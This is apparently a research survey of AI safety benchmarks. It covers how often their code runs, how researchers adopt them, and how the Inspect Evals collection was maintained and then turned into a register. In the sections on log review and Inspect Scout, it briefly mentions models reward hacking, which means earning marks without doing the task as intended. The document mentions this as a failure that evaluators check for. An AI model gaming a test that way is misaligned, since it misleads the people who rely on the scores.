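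Larger surveys check what repositories contain but don't run the code. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) covers 9,018 papers on language models, 75% of which linked to code or a project page. Among the GitHub repositories that still had content, 3,860 specified their packages or environment and 1,778 did not. Another 460 papers linked to repositories that were empty or deleted. A list of packages doesn't guarantee that the code runs, particularly if it omits the versions, so the count of 3,860 probably overstates how many a new user could run without repairs.

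*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks and classes 137 of their GitHub repositories as "stale", but it does not define the term or test the code. Inactivity is a poor guide to whether a benchmark still runs, because one with pinned packages and its own copy of the data may work for years without an update, and frequent edits can introduce faults. None of these later studies repeats the four-hour test on newer safety benchmarks. Until someone does, it seems reasonable to expect that perhaps half of them will need some repair.

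### When the code runs but the result changes

Running a script to completion is easier than reproducing the published result. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers from two 2024 software engineering conferences. Of these, 18 used OpenAI's models and seemed at first to provide complete code and data. On closer examination, only five were complete enough and could run.

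The researchers put those five experiments into containers, supplied missing packages and ran each one repeatedly. They considered a result reproduced if the published figure fell within a 95% interval estimated from the new runs. None of the five studies was fully reproducible, though two seemed partly so. OpenAI may have changed the models in the meantime, so the code was not necessarily at fault.

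This kind of failure is less serious for a safety benchmark in one way, because people mostly want to run the benchmark on new models, and they can still do that even if nobody can reproduce the score of a model from 2024. But they lose the most obvious way to check their installation, which is to rerun an old model and compare the score with the published one.

Average agreement with published results can also hide large individual differences. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to rebuild 30 published attack methods. The new success rates were only 0.26 percentage points higher than the originals on average, because increases and decreases largely cancelled out. The mean absolute difference was 5.7 points.

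### A checklist for benchmark authors

Chu and colleagues propose a checklist for people who release safety benchmarks. Its technical items are:

| Item | What the author should provide |
|---|---|
| Dependencies | Exact versions of all critical packages, especially client libraries for language models |
| Runnable example | A minimal script that finishes in a reasonable time and works with those versions |
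| Installation guide | The required Python version and step-by-step instructions, without fixed paths to the author's own folders |
| Data guide | The expected format, sample data and any preprocessing steps |
| Maintenance | Regular checks that the code still works, and possibly a container |

The first three items address the faults that the testers met most often. Of the 42 survey respondents, 38 wanted a minimal example, and 36 would accept code that runs after some debugging. Only one of the repositories offered a container. The testers did not use containers to standardise their own set-up either, so some of their difficulties may have been specific to their server. Another checklist, in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), also includes documentation such as a code repository and a readme, so that others can check the work independently.

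In their checklist, Chu and colleagues ask for an example that runs but not for its expected result. This is an important gap, because a user who has repaired the client library can confirm that the script finishes but not that it still measures the same thing. Benchmark authors could close most of this gap by releasing the scorer's unit tests and one stored, fully formatted prompt with the code. If a repair changes the result of either check, the user finds out before paying for a full run. Neither check would catch a problem with timeouts, so the script should also report how many replies were empty or missing.

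Authors also need someone else to try the code, because their own computers already have the right packages and folders. AI agents can do part of this work. In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave agents papers and their repositories, then compared the problems the agents found with those users had reported on GitHub. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, found at least one problem related to a reported one for about 90% of the papers, without running any code. It could still have missed other problems in those repositories. An author could ask an agent to read the repository first, then have a colleague install it on a clean machine and write down every step the guide leaves out.

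Agents will probably also make it easier for users to repair broken code. This would not make the results more comparable, because two agents can repair the same fault differently, as the two testers did. Anyone who publishes a score from repaired code should therefore publish the changes too, whether a person or an agent made them.

### What users report about evaluation libraries

A benchmark inside a shared library doesn't need its own code for calling models, so it avoids faults like those in the client-library case. Users of libraries still have problems, many of which are recorded publicly in GitHub issues, where people post bug reports, requests and questions. Zhao and colleagues collected 19,638 issues, up to 6 January 2026, from the 57 libraries they studied. Those libraries cover machine learning in general, including vision and speech, so only some of the issues concern safety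 tests.

Two of the researchers labelled a random sample of 377 issues by hand, recording the stage of the evaluation at which each problem arose and its main cause. They then used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to label the rest. After the team set aside off-topic posts and general software maintenance, 16,560 issues about running evaluations remained. The largest share, 41.4%, arose at the specification stage, when the user chooses the model, data and scoring.

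| Main cause | Share of issues |
|---|---|
| Missing feature | 24.3% |
| Missing, incomplete or outdated documentation | 20.3% |
| Missing validation of inputs, outputs or settings | 17.2% |
| Scoring error | 8.3% |
| Change or failure in an outside package or service | 7.6% |
| Configuration error | 7.0% |
| Incompatible platform, hardware or Python version | 5.2% |
| Other causes | 9.1% |

The top three causes account for 61.7% of the issues. Many missing-feature issues are requests for a library to do more, but some involve crashes. In one example, a user's evaluation failed on several graphics processors because the library had no code for dividing the model between them. Missing validation means the library accepts something it should reject. For example, it might load a dataset that uses the label "decline" when the scorer requires "refuse", and then mark every correct refusal wrong.

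The broad pattern is more reliable than the exact order of the causes. The two researchers chose the same cause for 78% of the sample before discussing their choices. The language model later matched their agreed labels 89.3% of the time, but the team had adjusted the model's instructions until agreement was high, so it may have done worse on the remaining issues. Missing features (24.3%) are clearly more common than scoring errors (8.3%), but scoring errors and outside changes (7.6%) are too close to rank.

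These shares measure how often people report a problem, not how much harm it does. The 8.3% amounts to roughly 1,370 reports of code that ran but gave wrong results. A request for a new chart type counts as one issue, and so does the BBQ fault that misclassified more than 8,000 answers. Users who find a feature missing can look for another tool, but those affected by a scoring error may publish a wrong number without noticing. A maintainer who divided their time in proportion to these shares would therefore spend too little on scoring.

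The sample is also biased toward popular libraries. It includes only those with at least 500 GitHub stars and recent activity, and the most popular ones contribute the most issues. People who give up during installation never get far enough to find scoring problems, and many of them file no report. The count also includes problems that maintainers fixed years ago.

These biases help explain why the two studies give such different impressions. Setup and debugging problems caused every outright failure in Chu and colleagues' test, whereas outside changes and incompatible systems together make up only 12.8% of the library issues. Chu and colleagues counted every failed installation, but Zhao and colleagues could count only reported problems. Maintenance probably matters too, because an active library has people who can update its client code when a company changes its interface. Nearly all the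 libraries (94.7%) also offer a standard Python package. Their users may therefore have less trouble with installation and more with describing the test they want to run.

Zhao and colleagues did not measure how many of the 57 libraries install and complete an example on a clean machine, so their study has no figure comparable to the 50% of benchmark repositories that ran unmodified. If a benchmark exists both in its author's repository and in a maintained library, the library version is probably quicker to get working, but it may score answers differently from the original. A differential test would show whether it does.

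## What leads other researchers to adopt a benchmark or library?

A benchmark can run without repairs and still not be adopted, meaning used by anyone other than its authors. Nobody keeps a central record of which benchmarks people run, and a company can test its models on one every week without telling its authors. People who study adoption therefore count indirect signs of it.

### What the usual measures count

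| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Papers that mention the benchmark | Unpublished use, and whether the citing team ran it |
| GitHub stars | Accounts that bookmarked the repository | People who use the code without starring it |
| Downloads | Copies fetched from a host | Who fetched them, and how often they ran each copy |
| Dependent projects | Public software built on a library | Private software |
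| Use in model releases | Results that model developers choose to publish | Tests that they ran and kept to themselves |

Citation counts reflect a paper's age, where it appeared, and the size and fashions of its field, as well as how much its benchmark is used. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) records citations and stars for a list of benchmarks and treats both as approximate. Chu and colleagues adjust for age by dividing a paper's citations by the number of days since its release, and they exclude self-citations. Their measure still counts a team that only mentioned the benchmark in an introduction the same as one that ran it.

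GitHub stars have similar faults. JailbreakBench, a set of jailbreak tests, had about 366 stars and 59 forks (copies that users make in their own GitHub accounts) when Chu and colleagues looked, but neither figure includes people who only downloaded the files. Stars also tend to rise with publicity. Of 12 benchmarks whose code was released before the paper, 11 gained stars rapidly when the paper appeared.

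Download counts track use more closely but provide little information about the users. An automatic test that reinstalls a package every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that downloads one copy for 100 engineers adds one.

For libraries, dependent projects are more informative, because their developers rely on the library for their own work. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists 20 extensions and related projects for Inspect. Seven come from outside the institute and Meridian Labs, which develop Inspect together. These include Petri, Anthropic's framework for testing hypotheses about a model's alignment, and OpenBench, a set of evaluations from the company Groq. The other 13 come from Inspect's own developers, so they are not evidence of outside adoption.

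The measures can also disagree. Chu and colleagues ranked their benchmarks by citations per day and by stars per day, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.47, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Benchmarks that run inside a shared library are especially easy to undercount. A user quoted by Arcadia Impact says the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) based its version of Cybench, a hacking benchmark, on the copy in Inspect Evals. Those runs may not add a star or a download to the original Cybench repository.

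### Prominent authors and working code

Among the 31 safety benchmarks Chu and colleagues studied, one of the strongest correlates of citations per day was the prominence of a paper's best-known author, measured by h-index. An author with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. The rank correlation between the highest h-index on a paper and its citations per day was 0.71. With 31 papers, a rough 95% interval is 0.45 to 0.85, so the link is probably real but could be moderate or very strong. The benchmark's own success can explain little of this correlation, because one paper adds at most one to an author's h-index.

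The reason for the link is less clear. Readers may pay more attention to work by people they have heard of, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. Prominent researchers may also build better benchmarks or know more people who need one. Chu and colleagues had no measure of a benchmark's scientific quality and acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations.

Chu and colleagues tried two regressions, which estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant, but each had eight factors and only 31 papers. In the first, a higher h-index went with more citations, while a higher total citation count for the most-cited author went with fewer. This combination makes little sense, since the two measures usually rise together. In the second, benchmarks with more coding errors had more citations. Chu and colleagues describe both models as unstable and don't rely on them.

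Benchmarks whose example scripts ran, with or without repairs, also had significantly more citations per day than those with no accessible code (p = 0.004). Chu and colleagues conclude that researchers reward code that works, regardless of how well it is written.

The significant result compares 21 benchmarks whose code ran with seven that had no code at all, so it may only mean that papers without code get fewer citations. Even that is uncertain, because a broader test of whether code and data were available fell just short of significance (p = 0.058). A more direct test of whether researchers reward working code, comparing code that ran with code that didn't, was not significant. Only three benchmarks had code that failed to run, so a significant result was very unlikely.

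The results also do not establish that needing repairs reduces a benchmark's citations, because the difference in citations between benchmarks that needed repairs and those that ran unmodified was not significant. Benchmarks that ran unmodified had significantly more citations than those without accessible code (p = 0.005), while the difference between benchmarks that needed repairs and those without accessible code was not significant.

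Popularity might also lead to working code. An author who receives bug reports has a reason to fix the bugs, and the testers may have tried some popular repositories after such fixes. However, Chu and colleagues found no significant link between citations and how often authors updated their code, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

Chu and colleagues also found no significant link between any measure of adoption and code style or maintainability. However, with 27 repositories, a single test needs a correlation of about 0.38 to reach significance, and their correction for multiple tests raises that threshold further, so the study could easily have missed a modest preference for well-kept code. There is still reason to expect the effect to be small, because a user finds out quickly whether a script runs but may never read enough of the code to judge its style.

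In the survey by Chu and colleagues, most of the 42 respondents thought that an author's prominence, institution and location affect how much influence a paper or its code has. Seventeen thought publication status mattered, and 21 thought it did not. When asked what else mattered, four mentioned blog posts from large AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, a factor the study did not measure.

Of the 42 respondents, 20 said that higher-quality code makes them more willing to cite a paper, and 14 said it makes no difference. The question assumed that they did not have to reproduce the results, so people who need to run a benchmark may care more about code quality. The respondents volunteered through academic channels and described their own habits, which people don't always know well. Their answers are therefore poor evidence of what causes influence, though they are good evidence of what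 researchers believe about it.

Habit probably also influences which benchmarks researchers adopt. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, describes how some benchmarks become standard through citation culture. Other researchers then have to show results on them, even when a more specific test would suit the task better. Researchers may therefore choose an older safety benchmark over a new one with clean code and careful items simply because readers already know what a good score on the older one looks like.

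### Replacing in-house software with Inspect

Changing the software behind every test an organisation runs can take weeks, far longer than citing a benchmark, so the reasons for such a change are worth reading closely. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why the group, which evaluates advanced AI agents, switched from a framework it had built for its own needs and used for about a year. The announcement is undated, but it uses the AI Security Institute's old name, so it probably appeared between mid-2024 and February 2025.

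The group's old framework worked. It was small, and its developers had designed it around their own evaluations, which had run tens of thousands of samples. Apollo Research listed four costs of giving it up:

- It would have less control over design. Its own framework emphasised type safety, meaning checks that each piece of data is of the expected kind, and Inspect did not.
- A general library has to serve everyone, so it might be more complicated to use and debug.
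- New features would depend on the priorities of outside maintainers.
- Moving the existing evaluations might take weeks and would introduce new bugs.

Apollo Research's main argument for switching to a common library was that other groups were solving the same problems. Every team that tests agents needs secure sandboxes and a way to run many tasks at once, and Apollo thought it wasteful for each to build its own. Apollo had also found it painful to convert its evaluations into its partners' frameworks. A common library would remove that work and make methods easier to discuss, because Apollo and its partners would know the same code.

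These benefits depend on other people's choices. Apollo Research called Inspect the obvious "Schelling point", a game theory term for the option people choose because they expect everyone else to choose it. Many independent researchers already used Inspect by default. If every group picks the library it expects others to pick, an early lead can matter more than small technical differences, and a better library released later may struggle to attract users.

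Apollo Research then spent three months building and running evaluations in Inspect. It ran into various problems but judged none of them fundamental. Inspect also had features that the old framework lacked, such as tools for web browsing. The maintainers seem to have impressed the group most. They often answered complex questions within minutes or hours, and they added many requested features by the next morning. The group expected them to keep maintaining the software for at least a few years.

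In citation data, Chu and colleagues found no significant link between a benchmark's adoption and how quickly its authors answered questions on GitHub. The likely reason is that researchers can cite a benchmark without committing to use it. An organisation that builds all its tests on a library will need help for as long as it uses it, so someone who publishes a library for heavy users should probably give response times more weight than the citation results imply.

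Apollo Research had an interest in wider adoption, though, because it expected to gain more from Inspect as other groups joined, and it ended its account by encouraging them to do so. It also wrote at the time of the decision, before it could know whether the move would save as much work as it hoped. The account is best read as evidence of what one experienced group considered, and the drawbacks it admitted are more convincing than its forecasts.

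### Other users of Inspect

METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, similarly moved its evaluation infrastructure to Inspect from Vivaria, a platform it had developed in 2023. METR (2026) reported the move in January 2026 as part of an update that also enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. On Vivaria's home page (METR, *Vivaria*), METR recommends Inspect for new projects and says it is winding down work on new features for Vivaria. This recommendation is stronger evidence than a testimonial because it directs people away from METR's own product.

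The AI Security Institute lists Apollo Research as a user of Inspect and says that government institutions besides itself have adopted the library, but does not name them. It also quotes a METR employee who calls Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations and says that METR has built its own cloud platform on top of Inspect and contributes to the code. Readers can check the claim about METR against METR's own pages, but they cannot check the claim about unnamed governments.

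The AI Security Institute's summary of Apollo Research's decision to switch to Inspect is also slightly too favourable. The institute says Apollo cited features that would take it months to build, specifically secure sandboxes and tools for interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings). In the original announcement, Apollo gave these as examples of what it expected Inspect to add in future. Readers of the summary would assume that Inspect already had these features and that they had persuaded Apollo to switch.

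The fullest account of who uses Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made benchmarks, comes from a funding appeal. In autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact, which then managed the collection, named the AI Security Institute, CAISI, METR and the research organisation RAND among its users. Some users ran the benchmarks to measure what models can do, some used them as starting points for new evaluations, and some wanted to check that they had connected a new model correctly before a testing exercise. A familiar benchmark with known scores is useful for this check even to someone who doubts that it measures anything important, so wide use does not necessarily mean that people trust the score.

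The appeal includes eight supporting statements. Five seem to be from staff at the AI Security Institute, which helped found the collection and paid for its upkeep, and three are from people who had contributed code. None is from METR or RAND. One institute researcher wrote that the collection let the team test models on far more benchmarks than it otherwise could have. That is plausible, but Arcadia Impact had asked for statements in support of a grant, so critics were unlikely to send one.

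The same appeal also reports complaints. Six staff from the AI Security Institute and two from CAISI answered a call for feedback, and the problems raised included implementations that users did not trust enough to run unchecked. Arcadia Impact wanted money to fix these faults, so it had a reason to mention them, but it had little reason to invent unhappy users. The complaints suggest that organisations adopt a shared collection when it saves them more work than it causes, and that they can keep using it while doubting parts of it.

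All these accounts come from groups that switched to Inspect or from the people who supply it. A group that tried the library and kept its own software would have little reason to announce it. The accounts can explain why some well-resourced evaluators chose Inspect, but they cannot show what share of evaluators use it or how many tried it and left.

### Developers who do not know who uses their benchmarks

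Developers of safety benchmarks often know less about their users than Inspect's developers do. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of such benchmarks for about an hour each between November 2025 and January 2026. Four worked in industry at the time and one at a university. Their benchmarks and research covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language.

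The developers hoped people would use safety benchmarks to track progress, compare models and hold companies to account, but they often could not tell whether anyone did. One, who had put a benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, told Li and colleagues, "We didn't really know how our benchmark was being used." Two developers who had tailored or piloted their benchmarks with clients still did not know how others were using them. Hugging Face displays download counts, but these don't distinguish a model developer who used the data to make a decision from a student who opened it once.

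The developers in industry relied on internal tests rather than published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations. These tests drew on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. One developer contrasted these constantly changing tests with the fixed benchmarks published in journals or at conferences. Another doubted that a bad score on a safety benchmark has any clear consequence, and thought companies often publicise such benchmarks for public relations.

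A company has good reasons to prefer internal tests, since it can see from its logs what its users ask for and can add tests for a new kind of harm within days. But outsiders usually can't inspect these tests, so they can't compare the company's results with anyone else's. A company may also use ideas or items from a public benchmark in its private tests, and the benchmark's author would then be unable to find any evidence of that influence.

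The lack of feedback also affects maintenance. Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark after publication. The developer who had used Hugging Face planned to improve the benchmark over time, but lost the incentive because they couldn't tell whether anyone had adopted it. This problem can reinforce itself, since an outdated benchmark attracts fewer users, and an author who sees no users has little reason to update it. Li and colleagues suggest that standards bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could collect information on use and pass it to authors. An easier first step would be for people who run a benchmark privately to send its author a short note.

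Five interviews cannot show how common any of this is. Li and colleagues recruited mainly through their own contacts and social media, and none of the five interviewees listed dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, as their focus. Developers of dangerous-capability benchmarks may have closer contact with users, because government institutes run some of these benchmarks directly. The findings about industry fit an earlier interview study that Li and colleagues cite, in which practitioners who used AI benchmarks often considered them insufficient for making decisions.

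### Which benchmarks appear in model releases?

Model announcements give another view of adoption, since they show which results companies want the public to see. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, highlighted in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks across 139 model releases, and 112 of those releases highlighted at least one.

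Most benchmarks (63.2%) were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most popular, a set of problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition for school students, appeared in 46.8% of the releases analysed. The tenth most popular appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. Even the most popular benchmarks were therefore missing from most releases, so readers often had no shared test for comparing two new models.

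According to Baack and colleagues, none of the 231 benchmarks addresses bias, potential harms or safety. For example, they found no test of resistance to prompt injection or of how a model portrays race or gender. This absence is striking, but the dataset covers only what companies advertise in press releases and company blogs. It leaves out model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's properties and usually report their safety results. A developer could therefore have run a dozen safety benchmarks on a model and still be counted as highlighting none.

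The count of zero safety benchmarks also depends on how safety is defined. Baack and colleagues' factuality category covers knowledge of simple facts and the ability to avoid hallucinations. Chu and colleagues treat hallucination as one of their three safety topics, so by their definition at least some of the 11 factuality benchmarks could count as safety benchmarks, including SimpleQA, the eighth most popular in the dataset. Two health benchmarks also fall in a category that covers both the accuracy and the safety of medical answers. Benchmarks that test refusals, bias or resistance to attack would still be absent.

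GPQA Diamond, the science test that came second in popularity, shows how adoption can change a benchmark's purpose. Its creators wanted to support research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose answers are too difficult for people to check easily. That is a safety problem, but model developers mostly present the score as evidence of reasoning or knowledge. Counting how often the benchmark appears would make it look like one of the most successful products of safety research, although hardly any of that use concerns oversight.

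Known faults do not seem to discourage developers much from using a benchmark. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test, had answers that published research directly contradicted. More than 60% of the test's mentions in the 2025 announcements came after that review. The test had been public for about half a year before the review, so roughly half its mentions would have come afterwards even at a constant rate. The criticism had no visible effect on its use, which is consistent with the weak link between quality and citations in safety research.

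Developers also adopt benchmarks they wrote themselves. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had fully or partly created and then used on its own models, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. A company's research team already has at least one user for a new test, while an academic author has to persuade a company to run it. A company's own benchmark may be sound, but its appearance in that company's announcement does not show that anyone else has adopted it.

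Model cards, the obvious place to look for outside safety benchmarks, often lack the necessary detail. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that the safety sections of cards for downloadable models frequently rely on general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content, without specifying how the model was tested, which failures occurred or what kinds of attack made it less safe. How much a card said about safety depended more on the developer than on the model's popularity. An author who searches these cards for a benchmark's name may find nothing even if the developer ran the benchmark.

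## What does it take to keep a shared collection of evaluations working?

Once other people rely on an evaluation, somebody has to answer their questions, repair the code when an outside package changes, and check that each repair doesn't change the score. A single benchmark's author might manage this in their spare time. A collection is harder to maintain because each evaluation has its own data, scorer and packages, and most of the original authors don't help. The maintainers of Inspect Evals have described in unusual detail how they checked contributions in 2025, how much effort this took, and why they changed the arrangement in 2026.

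### Choosing and porting an evaluation

By July 2025, the maintainers had run the collection for eight months, and it held more than 70 evaluations. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* describes how they chose benchmarks. They kept a roadmap of published benchmarks, estimated how hard each would be to implement, and gave some priority to the capabilities the collection covered least. They preferred agent tasks to plain questions, and benchmarks that leading models still found hard. They also looked for citations, a well-known laboratory or academic group behind the work, and published results to compare with. These last criteria favour established benchmarks, so the collection could do little to promote a good new test by an unknown author.

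Volunteers did much of the porting, rewriting published benchmarks to run on Inspect. Each group of five to ten engineers worked for five weeks under one technical project manager. After a week of onboarding, each contributor wrote a plan covering the benchmark's scope, its scoring, and how they would verify the port. The manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan, and later the draft code. Contributors also worked in pairs and ran each other's code on part of the data.

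Automated tests covered custom tools, scorers and access to outside data. People then read the logs to confirm that a leading model or a human could complete the items. This was probably the most valuable step, because it can reveal two problems that don't necessarily stop a run. A broken tool can make a model look less capable than it is, and a model can reward hack, earning marks without doing the task as intended.

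Finally, the contributor ran a leading model on part of the data and compared its score with that of the reference implementation. A gap of more than 5% called for an investigation. Such gaps were fairly common, and the maintainers attribute them to authors not publishing settings such as the temperature. They also complain of bugs in the authors' own code. If a contributor copies such a bug into the port, the two scores will agree and the port will pass.

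### What the 5% check could detect

Contributors were supposed to run the whole dataset when they could afford it, but they often ran a random subset that cost at most $100 or covered 10–20% of the data. The maintainers acknowledge that this adds noise, which can be estimated with a simple calculation.

Suppose a benchmark has 400 items and a published score of 60%, and a volunteer tests the port on 10% of them, or 40 items. A correct port will get 24 right on average. The maintainers do not specify whether 5% means percentage points or a proportion of the score. If it means points, the port passes with anything from 22 to 26 right. Treating the published score as exact and the items as independent, the chances are:

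| Port | Expected score | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 58% |
| Faulty, loses ten points | 50% | 30% |

A correct port would therefore fail 42% of the time, and a port with a serious fault would pass nearly a third of the time. If one port in five had such a fault, about 11% of the ports that passed would have it. Under the other reading of 5%, the allowance shrinks to three points and a correct port would fail 63% of the time.

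The check works much better on the full dataset, because both runs use the same 400 items and the only noise left is the randomness in the model's answers. With the within-item variance of 0.05 from the earlier example, the difference between two full runs has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a five-point gap is worth investigating. A volunteer who can't afford a full run could instead do a differential test of the port's scorer against the original. This needs no further calls to the tested model, but it doesn't check the prompts.

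Agent benchmarks sometimes produced no score to compare, because they had few tasks and the model completed none of them. Contributors then had to read the logs to make sure that the agent was not failing for an obvious, fixable reason.

The later instructions set an even smaller budget. They are in Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md*, a file of directions for AI coding agents that lists models from late 2025. The file calls for a results report that covers the full dataset or uses $5 of computing per model, whichever is cheaper. It recommends three models from at least two companies and sets a minimum of 20 items. With 20 items, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. A report that small can show that the evaluation runs with different companies' models, but it is weak evidence that the scores are right.

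### Money and staff

Arcadia Impact managed the collection under contracts with the AI Security Institute from January 2025. In its autumn 2025 funding appeal, it valued the work so far at about £110,000 and expected £53,000 for September to November. It had asked to double its staff from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time posts to 3, but budget limits and a new requirement to include value-added tax left it with 1.2. The collection then held more than 90 evaluations, or about 75 per full-time post.

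Because users and contributors had complained about slow replies, the team promised a first response to proposed code and bug reports within three days, and follow-ups on code within 24 hours. It calculated that meeting these targets more than 80% of the time would take at least 68 hours of engineering, presumably each week, but it expected to have fewer than 45. Urgent requests from prominent users, which could need an answer within about a day, added to this work.

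Many of the problems came from outside the collection. When a Hugging Face package moved to version 4.0.0, some evaluations stopped working entirely. Some problems can't be fixed by changing the code. The catalogue that Arcadia Impact and its partners publish still lists MATH, a set of competition problems, with a note that the dataset was taken offline because of a copyright complaint from the Art of Problem Solving.

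Arcadia Impact asked for another $50,000, which would raise the quarter's budget to about £90,000 and pay for three posts. That comes to roughly £1,000 per evaluation for three months, though the money also covered new evaluations and management. Donors on Manifund, a website for funding projects, supplied the full amount. Two of them wrote that a larger funder should take over, and one suggested hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. The gap between 1.5 posts and 1.2 does not depend on anyone's estimate, though an organization asking for money has reason to stress how much staff it needs.

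Some of the wider work on Inspect has had even shorter funding. In Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to inspect*, a contributor asks for another 10k to cover the next month while looking for long-term support. The contributor says Meridian Labs had already based parts of two of its packages on the work. Grants of one to three months are poorly suited to a shared package, because each evaluation it accepts has to be maintained indefinitely.

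### From one package to a register

By May 2026, Inspect Evals held more than 120 evaluations, about 70% more than ten months earlier. These contain more than 200 tasks, because one evaluation can include several. FORTRESS, for example, has one task for adversarial requests and another for benign ones. The AI Security Institute also advertises over 200 ready-made evaluations, but that figure is for Inspect as a whole, and the catalogue in UK AISI's *Evals* includes tests from other packages, such as Meridian Labs' Inspect Harbor.

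Since May 2026, Inspect Evals has only listed new evaluations in its register, and their authors keep the code. According to Inspect Evals, its maintainers used to enforce code standards but now offer them only for self-review, and Generality Labs' template for new evaluations includes these standards.

The Inspect Evals maintainers give two reasons for the change, both conflicts between things users want. Users want results that stay the same over time, but they also want to install one package and run anything in it. If one benchmark needs version 1 of a library and another needs version 2, pinning both versions makes the combined package impossible to install. Leaving them unpinned exposes both benchmarks to changes in the library. Containers and separate environments avoid the conflict, but the maintainers found them less convenient for users and developers.

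The other conflict is between quality and ease of contribution. Users want evaluations they can trust, and the maintainers knew of no way to guarantee that without thorough checks. Requiring those checks for every submission discouraged contributors and took more work as the collection grew.

The maintainers point to Helm, a package manager for cloud software that is unrelated to Stanford's HELM library. Helm's single package repository also grew too large, and its developers replaced it with separate repositories and a central index. The comparison works well for conflicts between packages but is less reassuring about quality, because broken cloud software will often crash, while a broken evaluation can keep producing believable scores.

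### What the register checks

To list an evaluation, its author submits a short file with the repository's address, the exact commit, the tasks and a description. The Inspect Evals user guide describes two rounds of checks. In one round, which nobody can override, ordinary code confirms that the file has the required fields, the repository is public, the commit exists, and no other entry has the same name.

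If the entry is new, points to different code or changes its description, Anthropic's Claude then reads the author's repository. It checks that each named task exists and has a dataset and a scorer, and that the description matches the code. It also looks for security problems, such as cryptocurrency mining, theft of passwords and keys, or a setup that runs model-written code directly on the user's computer. Problems that Claude flags block the entry until the author fixes them or a maintainer waives them, and authors can appeal.

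Neither round runs the evaluation. Claude's "runnability" check only establishes that the code contains the right parts, so code with mismatched package versions or a wrong file path, the most common faults in Chu and colleagues' test, could pass. The checks also do not compare scores with published ones. An entry can include results and the commit that produced them, but this commit may be older than the one the register links to, so anyone relying on the scores should first check that the two match. An update that changes only the results does not trigger Claude's review.

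The data can also change, because the commit pins the author's code but not any dataset that the code loads by name alone. In explaining the move, the maintainers list pinning external files as a requirement for an author's repository. The user guide's list omits this requirement, and none of the described checks covers it.

### Who does the work under each arrangement

| | Central package | Register |
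|---|---|---|
| Quality | Tests, log reading and human review before acceptance | Checks of the entry and a reading of the code; other quality information is advisory |
| Cost | Mostly the maintainers' | Mostly the authors', plus users' own checks |
| Adding an evaluation | Up to five weeks in a volunteer group, then review | One short file, if the code already exists |
| Repairing one | One fix reaches everyone who upgrades | The author fixes the code, then someone updates the link |
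| Responsibility for repairs | The maintainers | The author |

The register is better for adding evaluations quickly, and it stops an update to one from breaking another. It may also help less prominent authors, because a listing no longer depends on the maintainers choosing their benchmark. However, someone still has to check each evaluation. In 2025, Arcadia Impact cited users who ran their own quality checks as evidence of wasted and duplicated effort. Under the register, those checks become a normal part of using a new evaluation. If ten teams each spend a day checking an evaluation that one reviewer could have checked in two days, together they spend eight more days than the reviewer would have.

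Repairs are the weakest part of the new arrangement. If an author changes jobs, the linked code stays as it was, which helps anyone reproducing an old result, but nobody is obliged to fix it if a change to an outside service breaks it. If the author deletes the repository, users can no longer download the code through the link. The maintainers could reduce this risk by keeping copies of registered code where the licence allows it.

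The maintainers still accept fixes to the evaluations in the central package, so the collection now has a closely checked part and a lightly checked part, divided by submission date. A little-used mathematics test from 2025 therefore gets more attention from the maintainers than a new test of dangerous capabilities. It would make more sense to reserve the full checks for evaluations of any age that governments and companies use to make decisions about models, and to leave the rest to the register. The maintainers say they may add baseline standards or a visible quality score, and either would be a step in this direction.

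Stanford's HELM went into maintenance mode about three weeks after Inspect Evals stopped accepting new evaluation code. HELM's old evaluations remain in one place, with less upkeep. The Inspect Evals maintainers still look after their older evaluations but leave new ones to their authors. This is the better choice for users who need current tests, provided that those authors maintain their work.

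### AI agents as porters, reviewers and auditors

Coding agents now do some of the upkeep of Inspect Evals. Its instruction file covers reviewing an evaluation against a checklist, bringing one up to standard, and repairing a failed test. An agent working through the checklist rates its confidence that it understands each item. If its confidence is high, it makes the change; if medium, it makes the change and writes down its questions; if low, it leaves the code alone. For a failed test, the agent reads the error report, tries a repair, reruns the test, and proposes the change to the maintainers.

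Agents also help read logs, which used to take people a long time. The tool Inspect Scout uses a model to flag attempts that failed because of network trouble, a missing package, a badly formatted answer or a refusal, as well as apparent successes that came from reward hacking. The target is for at most 10% of attempts to have such errors, and ideally at most 5%. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* requires this analysis for each model in the results report. It also calls for a report on whether the evaluation's name, data and scoring fit what it is supposed to measure. A human maintainer then reads the code before accepting it into the package.

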